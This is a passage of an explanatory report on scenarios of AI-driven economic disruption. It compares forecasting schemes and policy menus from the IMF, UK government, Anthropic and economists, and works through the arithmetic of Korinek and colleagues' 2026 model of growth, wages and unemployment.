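# Mild and Major Economic Disruption from AI: Scenarios and the Policies Matched to Them

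## How scenarios of mild and major disruption are drawn up

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change the economy about as much as the internet did, or it may take over a large share of paid work within a few years. Planners usually describe two broad cases. In the mild case, AI raises productivity modestly, and most displaced workers find other jobs with help from familiar programs such as retraining and unemployment benefits. In the major case, AI displaces workers so quickly or lastingly that the labor market can't absorb them, and income shifts strongly to people who own capital such as company shares, buildings and machines. Since 2023, economists, central bankers, governments and AI companies have developed detailed versions of both cases and matched policies to them.

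Governments have to set policy before they know which case will arrive, because legislatures pass budgets every year and the pension formulas, tax codes and benefit rules they write can stay in force for decades. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, compares published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent. The two ends are not strictly comparable, since some of the forecasts concern world output or productivity across 47 countries and the commentary applies them all to the United States, but that mismatch cannot account for so wide a gap. Budget writers still pick a number. According to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), the Congressional Budget Office, whose projections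 guide the US Congress, projects that AI will add 0.1 percentage point a year to business-sector productivity growth over the coming decade.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes one possible future in detail so that readers can consider how well a tax, a benefit or a regulator would work in it. It is not meant as a prediction, unlike a forecast, which gives the outcome its maker thinks most likely or the odds of several outcomes.

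The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) bases its five futures for British policymakers on a distinction between risk and deep uncertainty. An insurer can use data to calculate a risk, such as the odds of a house fire, but under deep uncertainty even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, and more data will not resolve this. The office therefore did not assess how likely each future is. It also left out any new action by the UK government, so that departments can test how their own proposals would change each future.

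Planners call a policy robust if it does acceptably well in every scenario, even if it is best in none. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), Korinek, then an economist at the University of Virginia, borrowed this reasoning from investors, who spread their money because they do not know which asset will do well. He advised governments to stress-test their institutions by running tax systems, safety nets and financial rules through each scenario and repairing whatever fails.

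Without probabilities, though, it is hard to justify an expensive measure that helps only in the major case. A finance minister who hears that this case is "plausible" has learned little about how much to spend on it. Cheap measures that help in every scenario can be justified without probabilities. Korinek partly filled this gap by giving each of three scenarios a better than 10 percent chance. The organizers of a survey that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes went further. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public to choose among three scenarios of AI progress by 2030, thus using the scenarios to produce a forecast.

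The choice of cases matters too, because readers tend to take the mildest and most dramatic as the limits of what could happen. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents modest, substantial and extreme cases for the United States up to 2030. The paper comes from Anthropic, which makes and sells the Claude AI models and so has a commercial stake in how governments respond to AI. According to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's plain-language guide to the paper, outside economists who read a draft disagreed about both ends of the range. Some thought the extreme case was better suited to a thought experiment, and others thought the modest case understated what the data already show.

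### Terms that recur

Many of these scenarios start with tasks before moving to jobs. Anthropic's guide uses a nurse's day as an example. Automation means AI does a task in place of the worker, such as charting a patient's vital signs or ordering ward supplies. Augmentation means AI helps the worker do a task, for instance by drafting discharge instructions for the nurse to finish. Some tasks, such as bathing a patient, stay with people because AI cannot do them, and new tasks appear, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

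Automating part of a job does not always cut the number of people who do it. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), summarizes research on this point by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Satellite navigation took over knowing the streets, the expert part of driving a taxi. More people could then do the work, so employment rose while wages stagnated or fell. Proofreading software took over the inexpert part of proofreaders' work, which left fewer jobs at higher pay.

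Diffusion, the adoption of AI by firms and workers, can lag far behind what AI can do. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of running some leading models has dropped by over 99 percent, yet unclear regulation, compliance costs, distrust and organizational inertia still hold firms back.

The labor share is the part of national income paid for work rather than for owning capital. In the United States it is about 60 percent. Total pay can rise even when the labor share falls. If an economy grows from 100 to 120 while the labor share drops from 60 to 55 percent, workers together receive 66 instead of 60, and owners of capital receive 54 instead of 40. Total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technical progress, is output per combined unit of labor and capital. It rises when the same workers produce more with the same machines. Dynan and colleagues study the federal budget,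 and they build their scenarios on TFP because faster TFP growth raises national income and tax revenue.

Unemployment can be temporary or lasting, and the remedies differ. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) explains that lower interest rates can help when a downturn has cut demand for workers in general, but cannot restore demand for skills that employers no longer want. Barr warns that policymakers may struggle to tell the two apart while events are still unfolding. This matters because some remedies for a temporary shock do harm in a lasting one. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its June policy framework that certain measures it favors at first could later make matters worse by tying income more tightly to employment just when governments need to loosen that tie.

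### Choosing what to vary

Korinek's 2023 scenarios differ in whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task a human being can. The business-as-usual scenario assumes that people can always move on to more complex work as machines take over the simpler kind, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. AI automates a range of cognitive tasks, and the affected workers move into jobs that are on average more productive than the ones they lost. The other two scenarios assume that the brain is a computing device with an upper limit, which machines will eventually reach. AGI arrives after 20 years in one and after five in the other, which, counting from December 2023, means the end of 2028.

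In all three cases wages rise at first, while labor is scarce. In the AGI cases they then plummet as machines come close to doing everything, while output surges. Korinek was fairly hopeful about this because replacing people with machines causes both changes, so the economy would have the means to compensate workers. He also listed factors that could slow the rollout, including chip shortages and a public preference for human priests, judges and lawmakers.

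The two AGI cases end in the same place but allow different amounts of time to adjust. Dynan and colleagues explain that if demand for a skill fades slowly, some of the people who have it retire and newcomers train for something else, so fewer workers lose a job. Korinek wanted governments to watch for signs of which path they were on, such as AI test scores, investment, adoption and labor statistics, and suggested starting small basic incomes that they could enlarge later.

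A scenario based on an arrival date, however, rests on the unstated assumption that employers will hand a job to AI once it can do it. The Government Office for Science treats capability and adoption as separate uncertainties. Its staff score each scenario from 1 to 5 on these and four others, including labor displacement. For the first edition, drafted in 2023, they combined the two extremes of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones and had experts vote on a shortlist of 13 to arrive at five scenarios. In the 2026 edition they made displacement a separate uncertainty, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs.

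Two of the resulting scenarios share a capability score of 3, at which AI can automate most of what a remote worker does. In "Augmented Growth", law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more, and overall unemployment stays stable. In "Transformation Economy", most firms automate the roles that people can perform remotely. Only half of the replaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment rises to recession levels. AI is weaker in "Open Frontier", with a capability score of 1, but the displacement score is higher than in "Augmented Growth" because firms use cheap, openly available models to replace junior staff. The office chose the scores and wrote the stories to fit them, so the stories show only that such combinations are coherent.

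Barr described one scenario of gradual adoption and another of a "jobless boom", in which layoffs soar and many people become essentially unemployable. Barr also included a possibility that Korinek's dates leave out, in which AI stalls because training data, electricity or capital run short. A stall would reduce the risk to workers but increase the risk to lenders. Barr cited an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion in new debt over five years, and some of that debt would go bad if demand for the new data centers fell short. The UK's mildest scenario, "Slow Burn", also includes financial losses, with a market correction in 2028 that wipes out many start-ups and slows growth for a time.

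Unlike the other schemes, which classify possible futures, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) classifies policies. It groups nine ideas, most of them from outside economists and policy researchers, under three headings according to how fast and how severe the disruption turns out to be.

Four ideas suit nearly all scenarios: subsidies for employers who train workers (about $10,000 per trainee a year in the US version), tax rules that favor retraining over layoffs, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centers and power lines. Two are for a moderate scenario, which Anthropic defines by measurable wage declines and job losses across large portions of the workforce. One is aid starting at around $700 million a year, modeled on a US program for workers who lost jobs to imports. The other is a tax on computing power or on tokens, the units of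 text that AI models produce and AI companies charge for. The other three ideas are for fast-moving scenarios with dramatic job losses: sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, whose returns would belong to the state or its citizens, a value-added tax, and new revenue sources such as a low-rate tax on business wealth.

Anthropic states that the ideas are not necessarily its own positions, but it could gain or lose from some of them. It has campaigned for the permit reforms, which would help it build, and it acknowledges that the token tax, which it wants governments to study seriously, would cut its revenue. A planner would find the headings hard to apply because the post gives no figure at which moderate disruption becomes fast-moving.

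### The IMF exercise of December 2025

The IMF took another approach, fixing what AI can do and varying only how fast economies adopt it. On December 10 and 11, 2025, it held a workshop with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, a University of Virginia group that Korinek headed. The agenda, *Scenario Planning Workshop on the Global Economic and Financial Implications* (2025), lists a half-day, closed-door exercise on the second day, with scenarios developed in collaboration with the Windfall Trust, an organization that works on AI's economic consequences. Around 50 people took part, under a rule that forbids attributing remarks to anyone. Barhoumi and colleagues, who wrote up the results, count about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts in their appendix. The participants' employers included the Federal Reserve Board, Google DeepMind, the RAND research institute and several universities.

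Both scenarios assume that AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and that by the early 2030s it is technically able to do most cognitive and physical work, with the help of robots. The organizers took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies. They knew it was much faster than the median economic forecast and chose it to prepare for events outside the usual range.

Under "baseline diffusion", adoption is slow and uneven. Many countries pass restrictive rules and protect existing jobs. Licensing requirements and the cost of human supervision slow the use of AI in services, and safety standards slow the use of robots in factories and mines. In 2027 investors begin to doubt the AI companies' projections, and firms that borrowed to build data centers run into financial trouble. Under "runaway diffusion", AI spreads quickly with few legal limits, partly because AI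 agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) drive the process. Robots build more robots. Some firms operate with few employees or none, and a handful of large AI companies hold much of the economic power.

The participants split into six groups of seven or eight, and each group worked on one scenario and a set of topics in two sessions. In the first, "Status Quo", they assumed that governments changed nothing. In the second, "Governments Respond", they added the interventions they thought likely or important.

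The groups expected that, without a change of policy, both scenarios would bring higher productivity and pressure on jobs. Machines would displace routine office and manual work, some highly skilled workers would gain, and owners of capital would capture a large share of the proceeds. In the baseline, licenses, unions and political protection would shield older workers, so the losses would fall on the young and inexperienced, some of whom would stop looking for work. The groups could not say whether prices would rise or fall. Automation would push prices down by expanding supply, and people without wages would push them down by buying less, but the rush to invest would push them up.

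The groups saw danger for the financial system well before the full gains from AI arrive. In the runaway scenario, mass job losses lead households to default on their loans, which hurts banks with large consumer lending. Loans for AI equipment are harder to assess because the equipment may soon be obsolete, and trading programs that move together could inflate bubbles. The groups expected advanced economies, above all the United States, to gain most. Migration to rich countries would probably decline because those countries would need fewer workers.

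Governments respond first through taxes. Lower employment shrinks the income tax base, and a higher corporate tax replaces only part of the lost revenue because companies and capital can move abroad. The groups favored taxing individuals on their capital income and advised against blunt "robot taxes". They wanted benefits that people can receive without a record of formal employment, and in more extreme cases they expected pressure for something like a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every person whether or not they work. They expected that central banks would have noisier inflation signals and weaker tools, and that financial supervisors would need to track lending to AI-dependent firms. They also called for action on market concentration and for international agreement on taxation and technical standards.

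The "baseline" in this exercise assumes very powerful AI that society partly resists, with displaced workers, a squeeze on the young and a financial shock in 2027. The term can mislead, because in most economic writing it means the path on which nothing unusual happens. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that slow and uneven adoption remains broadly compatible with existing fiscal and monetary frameworks. That may well be right, but it would be little comfort to young people who cannot find a first job.

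The exercise produced informed judgment but no unemployment or growth figures for either scenario. Both scenarios assumed rapid progress in AI, so the exercise also did not test policies for a world in which AI falls short of expectations.

The Windfall Trust used a similar format again in July 2026, in Washington, with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, unions and civil society groups. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how 46 participants considered a "Slow" and a "Fast" version of 2030 and looked for steps worth taking in 2026 under either. They found some, such as wider eligibility for unemployment benefits and more training through community colleges. But many worried that their proposals might not be enough for the "Fast" future, which suggests that a policy can look robust only because it is too small to do badly in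 any scenario.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What varies | Cases | Horizon | Probabilities given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek, 2023 | Arrival date of AGI | 3 | 5 to 20 years | Each above 10 percent |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Speed and severity of disruption | 3 | Open | No |
| Barhoumi and colleagues (IMF), December 2025 | Speed of diffusion | 2 | 5 years | No |
| Barr, February 2026 | Progress and adoption of AI | 3 | Open | No |
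| Survey described by Wladawsky-Berger, 2026 | Progress of AI | 3 | 2030 | Respondents choose |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | Six scored uncertainties | 5 | 2030 | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Unemployment rate | 3 | Open | No |
| Dynan and colleagues, July 2026 | TFP growth, job losses, who gains | 4 | 30 years | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, September 2026 | Tasks affected, use of AI, gains per task, automation or augmentation | 3 | 2030 | No |

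The rows are less independent than they look. Korinek wrote the 2023 scenarios, co-organized the IMF workshop, sat on the economic advisory council that Anthropic consulted for its October 2025 list, and by September 2026 was working at Anthropic as an economist. Agreement among these schemes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independently developed ones would be.

The labels also mean different things in different sources. Dynan and colleagues describe their worst case as one of "major permanent job displacement", yet it raises the unemployment rate by only 2 percentage points over 30 years, to 6 or 7 percent from a starting point between 4 and 5 percent. Anthropic's June framework sets its second level of response at unemployment of about 10 percent, so a government that followed the framework's headline measure might treat the economists' worst case as a fairly ordinary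 labor market. Most of the job loss in that case is people leaving the labor force, so the unemployment rate does not count them.

The scenarios also differ in speed, which makes them harder to compare. In the middle case of Korinek and colleagues, AI makes the economy 8.3 percent larger by 2030 than it otherwise would be. In the mildest case of Dynan and colleagues, a gain of that size takes well over a decade. Yet unemployment reaches only 4.6 percent in the faster case, against nearly 12 percent in the extreme one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). A large change in output can thus come with a small change in employment, and a policy reserved for "major" disruption may start at 7 percent unemployment under one scheme and at 12 percent under another.

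## How assumptions about AI become growth and job losses in a model

In an economic model, assumptions about AI determine how much output rises and how many people lose their jobs. Korinek and colleagues generate their modest, substantial and extreme cases from one set of equations, changing only a few inputs. Readers can reproduce much of the result with a calculator and see which assumptions matter most.

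### Tasks, workers and machines

The model treats US output as the product of many tasks. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and an instance is one performance of it. Either labor or capital carries out each instance, whichever costs less. Capital includes AI systems, so when AI takes over a contract review, the payment goes to the owners of capital instead of a lawyer.

Tasks also depend on one another. For example, a firm that drafts designs twice as fast still needs people to build them. Korinek and colleagues represent this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that if one task becomes 10 percent cheaper than the rest, firms buy only about 5 percent more of it. A larger share of total spending then goes to tasks that remain slow and costly. People do most of those tasks, which supports their wages. Published estimates of this elasticity range from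 below one to above one, so the choice of 0.5 affects the model's results.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62.4 percent of workers, and AI affects only the tasks in these occupations. The rest work in all other occupations, such as construction, cleaning and driving. The division is coarse. Nurses count as cognitive workers because the group includes all healthcare practitioners, yet Anthropic's guide to the model names nursing as a job that a displaced coder might move into.

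Without AI, the model economy grows 2 percent a year, workers receive 60 percent of income, and 3.8 percent of the labor force is unemployed. The official unemployment rate was higher, at 4.2 percent in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so the model's unemployment figures are best read as changes from 3.8 percent. For example, unemployment of 4.6 percent in the substantial case is a rise of 0.8 points.

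### The inputs for 2030

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks (m): share of all human work, weighted by pay, that AI can affect | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion (d): share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per instance (a), in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share (ψ): part of AI use that replaces the worker | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
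| New human tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount (μ): strength of a job search outside one's own group, where 1 equals a search inside it | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The gains are in logarithms, which are easier to add up. A gain of 0.30 makes a task about 35 percent more productive, 0.45 makes it 57 percent more, and 0.80 more than doubles its productivity.

The 2030 values are assumptions, but the starting points are based on data. For mid-2026, the paper sets affected tasks at 0.14, based on how people use Claude at work, and diffusion at 0.10. Census Bureau surveys found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. The diffusion figure is lower because firms that adopt AI use it for few tasks and only some of the time. The gain per task is based on evidence from field trials and leading firms. An estimate from conversations with Claude was about four times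 as high, at 1.6, and even the extreme case uses only half of that estimate.

Usage data also informed the automation share. About half of the use of Claude's chat application looks like automation, as does about three quarters of the use through Claude's programming interface. The assumptions about new tasks draw on US history. New kinds of work roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half the rate of automation over the next 30 years. The modest case continues that slower rate, while the extreme case assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people.

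In all three cases, affected tasks and diffusion start at the same values in mid-2026 and then follow S-shaped curves. Nearly all the divergence between the cases comes after 2027, so a calm labor market in early 2027 would be consistent with any of them.

From the modest case to the extreme one, AI becomes more capable, replaces workers more often and creates fewer new tasks, and displaced workers have a harder time finding jobs. These changes need not happen together. AI could be very capable while people still have plenty of new work, but none of the three cases includes this combination.

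### Two products worked by hand

Multiplying affected tasks by diffusion gives the share of work done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent. Most of the model's results come from two further multiplications.

The gain, m × d × a, measures how much AI saves across all human work:

- modest: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.012
- substantial: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.054
- extreme: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.24

Net displacement, m × d × ψ × (1 − ρ), measures how much human work moves to machines after subtracting the new tasks:

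- modest: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.01
- substantial: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.0675
- extreme: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.27

From the modest to the extreme case, the gain grows 20-fold and net displacement 27-fold. The full model gives these results for 2030:

| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the path without AI | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| TFP, percent above the path without AI | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
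| Labor share, percent of income | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Average wage, percent above the path without AI | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Cognitive employment, percent change since mid-2026 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment rate, percent | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the easiest result to check. Labor accounts for 60 percent of costs, so TFP should rise by about 0.6 times the gain, or 0.7, 3.2 and 14.4 percent, which is close to the model's figures. The automation share doesn't affect this result, since a saving raises productivity equally whether AI replaces workers or helps them.

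GDP rises by more than TFP because AI also draws in investment. Machines need to take over the displaced work, and the capital stock in the substantial case ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would have been. The paper's approximate equation for GDP, with its fixed values filled in, is:

GDP gain ≈ gain + net displacement − 0.5 × ψ × gain − ⅓ × rise in the rental price of capital

The third term reflects the limited demand for tasks that have become cheap. The fourth reflects the rising cost of capital as firms compete for it. In the substantial case, the rental price of capital rises by about 0.045, so the sum is 0.054 + 0.0675 − 0.020 − 0.015, or about 0.086. This is in logarithms and converts to a gain of 9 percent, compared with 8.3 percent in the full model. In the modest case, the same calculation gives 1.7 percent, compared with 1.6 percent in the full model.

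In the extreme case the same equation gives 41 percent, well above the full model's 32.4 percent. The model's figure is lower because many displaced workers are still unemployed in 2030 or still in shrinking occupations. Rounding does not explain the gap, since the paper's exact equations for an economy in which workers change occupations freely give about 43 percent. Slow adjustment therefore costs roughly a tenth of GDP in the extreme case and less than 1 percent in the substantial one. Programs that help people change occupations could recover far more lost output in the extreme case, provided that, as the model assumes, there are jobs for them to move into.

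The approximate equation for the labor share starts with net displacement, because the whole wage bill of an automated task moves to capital even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. Higher spending on the tasks people keep offsets part of this loss, and more expensive capital adds to it. The equation gives labor shares of 59.4, 56.4 and 48.2 percent, and only the last is far from the full model's result.

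Workers spread out over the tasks that remain, so net displacement of 0.0675 does not mean that 6.75 percent of all jobs disappear. Suppose human work starts at 100 units, 62.4 of them cognitive. In the substantial case, 93.25 units are left, of which 55.65 are cognitive. The share of workers in cognitive work then drops from 62.4 percent to 59.7 percent, a relative fall of 4.4 percent. The same calculation gives falls of 0.6 percent in the modest case and 22 percent in the extreme case. All three figures are close to the model's results.

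When AI helps cognitive workers and makes their output cheaper, customers buy more of it, but not enough to keep all of those workers busy, because the elasticity is only 0.5. With an elasticity above one, demand would grow faster than productivity, and an occupation where AI mostly assisted people could add workers. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all, and Anthropic lists this among the unresolved criticisms.

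### From displaced work to unemployment

Unemployment rises in the model because wages adjust slowly and workers take time to find new jobs. If wages adjusted at once and workers could change occupations immediately, unemployment would stay at its normal level even in the extreme case.

When AI reduces demand for cognitive workers, firms would keep them all only if their wages fell. In the model, wages close only half of the remaining gap to that lower level each year. In the meantime, firms employ fewer people than want the work. They first cut jobs by not replacing workers who quit, then lay people off if that is not enough.

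Laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups but have little success outside their own. In normal times, about one in seven people who find work switch groups, which corresponds to a search discount of 0.17. Korinek and colleagues give two reasons for using lower values in the harsher cases. First, unemployed managers and professionals take a job outside cognitive work only 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers. Second, if a large part of the group has to search at once, its members compete for jobs that other employers have not yet created. They concede that nobody can estimate the discount precisely, because AI has not yet displaced a significant share of workers.

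Unemployment among cognitive workers rises from 2.9 to 4.5 percent in the substantial case and to 17.9 percent in the extreme case. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) reports that nearly 14 percent of all workers lose their jobs to AI in the extreme case, and fewer than half of them find new ones. This happens even though hiring is fastest in that case. Employers outside cognitive work advertise half of their missing positions each month, compared with a tenth in the modest case.

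### Why a much richer economy pays workers no more

In the extreme case, GDP is 1.32 times what it would have been without AI, and workers receive 45 percent of it. Their income therefore equals 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60 of GDP without AI, which is what they would have received anyway. The whole increase goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent.

The average wage nonetheless rises by 9.7 percent in this case, because the average covers only people with jobs. About 8 percent fewer people work, so total wages stay roughly the same.

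The total is unchanged, but there is a large shift in pay from cognitive workers to workers in all other occupations. Cognitive workers who keep their jobs earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, and 21.5 percent of cognitive jobs are gone, so the group's total pay falls by 31 percent. Pay per worker in all other occupations is 33.6 percent higher because the economy needs more of their work and few new workers have moved into those jobs. Electricians and cleaners, for example, would do very well in this scenario, at least until 2030. The gain to the whole economy exceeds the cognitive workers' loss, so a large enough transfer could compensate them, but the model does not include one.

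The substantial case is harder to classify as mild or major. Growth reaches 5.4 percent a year, faster than at the peak of the dot-com boom, while unemployment rises by less than a percentage point and cognitive workers earn almost the same as they would without AI. But the labor share falls by 4 percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. A government that looked only at jobs would call this case mild, but might not if it also considered who receives the income.

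### Pay cuts or layoffs

Korinek and colleagues found no agreed estimate of how fast wages adjust. People who keep their jobs seldom take a cut in nominal pay, which suggests that adjustment could take a decade. Workers who lose a job and find another commonly earn 10 to 20 percent less, which suggests that it could be quick. The authors chose a middle value and reran the extreme case with others:

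| Part of the wage gap left after a year | Cognitive wage, percent against no AI | Cognitive unemployment, percent | Unemployment, all workers, percent | GDP, percent above no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 36.6 |
| Half (main setting) | −11.5 | 17.9 | 11.9 | 32.4 |
| Three quarters | −2.9 | 21.7 | 13.9 | 30.5 |
| Nine tenths | +2.8 | 24.0 | 15.2 | 29.2 |

Every row assumes the same AI. With fully flexible wages, cognitive workers keep their jobs but earn 42 percent less than they would without AI. With very sticky wages, those still employed lose no pay, but nearly a quarter of cognitive workers are out of work.

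A government that judges disruption by the unemployment rate could miss the harm in the first row, where the rate is 3.1 percent, lower than without AI, but most of the workforce suffers a severe loss of income. Unemployment insurance would pay out little because few people would be unemployed. Payments to people whose wages had fallen would reach many more of those who lost income.

### When capital is slow to arrive

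The average wage depends heavily on how much new capital becomes available when its return rises. If investors will build any number of data centers at the usual rate of return, competition drives down the price of AI and the savings raise wages. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more. Each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital lowers the average wage by about two thirds of a percent.

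In the main setting, a 1 percent rise in the rental price brings forth 3 percent more capital. The authors say this is more than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They defend it on the grounds that much of the new capital is computing equipment, which firms can finance worldwide and build within a year or two. Other values change the average wage considerably:

| Extra capital for a 1 percent higher rental price | 1 percent | 3 percent (main setting) | 6 percent | Unlimited |
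|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, substantial case, percent against no AI | −1.6 | +2.1 | +3.7 | +5.6 |
| Average wage, extreme case, percent against no AI | −9.2 | +9.7 | +18.3 | +30.1 |
| GDP, extreme case, percent above no AI | 21.3 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |

Under the paper's approximate formula, the average wage in the substantial case falls below its no-AI path once the response drops below about 1.3 percent. Anthropic's guide reports that average wages rise in all three scenarios. That is true at the main setting and higher values, but at the lowest value in the table the average wage falls in both cases. Shortages of chips or electricity could keep the real response below the main setting.

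Workers can also lose income when GDP rises slightly. One variant combines the capability, adoption and gain per task of the substantial case with the automation share, search difficulty and lack of new tasks of the extreme case, and assumes scarce capital. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, while total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of what GDP would have been without AI. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this kind of technology "so-so" because it is just good enough to replace people but saves too little to offset the loss to workers. Planners who expect major disruption only from spectacular AI would overlook this case.

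### When wages collapse

The 2026 model stops at 2030 and leaves more than a third of human work beyond AI's reach. The earlier model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) has neither limit. It ranks all tasks by complexity, measured as the amount of computation a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises steadily.

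At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over the simple tasks, people concentrate on the harder ones, and output per worker grows. Labor stays scarce, so it earns more than capital. But as fewer tasks are left for people, more workers move into each one, and each additional worker adds less output. Eventually some workers have to do tasks that machines can do equally well, and the wage falls to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

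The point at which wages start to fall depends on how much capital the economy has. In one example with ten units of capital for every unit of labor, wages rise until machines do a little over 80 percent of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85 percent before machines reach 91 percent of tasks, so workers could see decades of rising pay shortly before the fall. The example holds capital fixed, but in reality higher returns attract investment, which makes labor scarce again and pushes wages back up. The outcome depends on whether automation or investment moves faster.

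With the parameter values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages grow fastest in the long run if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9 percent a year. If it shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse. In their business-as-usual scenario, it shrinks by 1 percent a year and wages rise indefinitely.

Three further simulations assume faster automation. Two use the 20-year and five-year timetables from Korinek's 2023 scenarios. Wages collapse in both before the last tasks are automated, after about three years on the five-year timetable. Output then grows by 18 percent a year while wages stagnate. In the third simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of work, but some tasks remain unautomated for technical, legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse there too, then start to recover around year nine, once the economy has built enough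 capital to make labor scarce again. In that case, income support could be temporary, though it would have to last much longer than ordinary unemployment benefits.

Investment may also run into physical limits. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even in their business-as-usual scenario.

The two models differ in the form the loss takes. In the 2024 model, wages fall as far as necessary to keep everyone employed, so the loss is entirely in pay. AI also affects every occupation in that model, whereas in the 2026 model one group's wages soar because robots never enter its line of work. Korinek co-wrote both, so the contrast comes from different assumptions rather than rival schools of thought. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek concludes from the range of outcomes that economic policy must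 be able to adapt as the path becomes clearer.

### What the 2026 model leaves out

The model's most important omission for the major case is a fall in spending. It assumes that firms can sell whatever the economy can produce, but people who lose their pay buy less, which can put other people out of work. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) describes a speculative essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah in which this mechanism causes a crisis. In the essay, companies replace staff with AI, demand for their products collapses, stocks fall by 38 percent, and displaced workers stop paying their mortgages. Axios considers several of the essay's assumptions questionable. The 2026 model cannot be used to test them because it has no demand shortfalls, recessions or financial system. It also leaves out spending on data centers, which supports employment during construction.

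The model also leaves out robots, which is largely why it stops at 2030. Rapid progress in robotics would threaten the occupations that absorb displaced workers in the model, so the 34 percent raise for those workers is one of its least secure results.

The model may also understate growth. In the model, AI speeds up research, but even in the extreme case the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Physical work slows research, and new ideas do not improve AI itself. Korinek and colleagues call this effect a likely lower bound, and several reviewers thought it too low. The extreme case accounts for self-improving AI only indirectly, by assuming a high gain per task.

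The model understates individual losses. In it, a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, with no reduction for lost experience. The model also has no one giving up and leaving the labor force, whereas most displaced workers do so in Dynan and colleagues' worst case, so the two studies' unemployment rates are not directly comparable.

The starting labor share of 60 percent is a conventional value. Axios reports that the actual share fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the difference may come from how statisticians measure the share. A lower starting share would still reduce the productivity gain from the same AI, because the model multiplies the gain by the labor share.

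The model leaves out politics and policy. In it, voters do not block data centers, legislatures do not restrict layoffs, and no one receives unemployment benefits or retraining. Users of Anthropic's online version can imitate a successful retraining program by shortening the time a displaced worker needs to find a job, but the model provides no evidence of how much a real program would shorten that time or what it would cost.

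## The case for mild disruption and stronger versions of existing programs

Economists who expect mild disruption mostly accept that AI is improving quickly, but they doubt that the economy will change as fast. Firms reorganize slowly, and the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the rest. If these economists are right, the modest scenario is the most realistic of the three that Korinek and colleagues describe, and most displaced workers will find other jobs. Governments could then help those workers by improving existing programs.

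### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known calculation in the case for mild disruption comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on that work.

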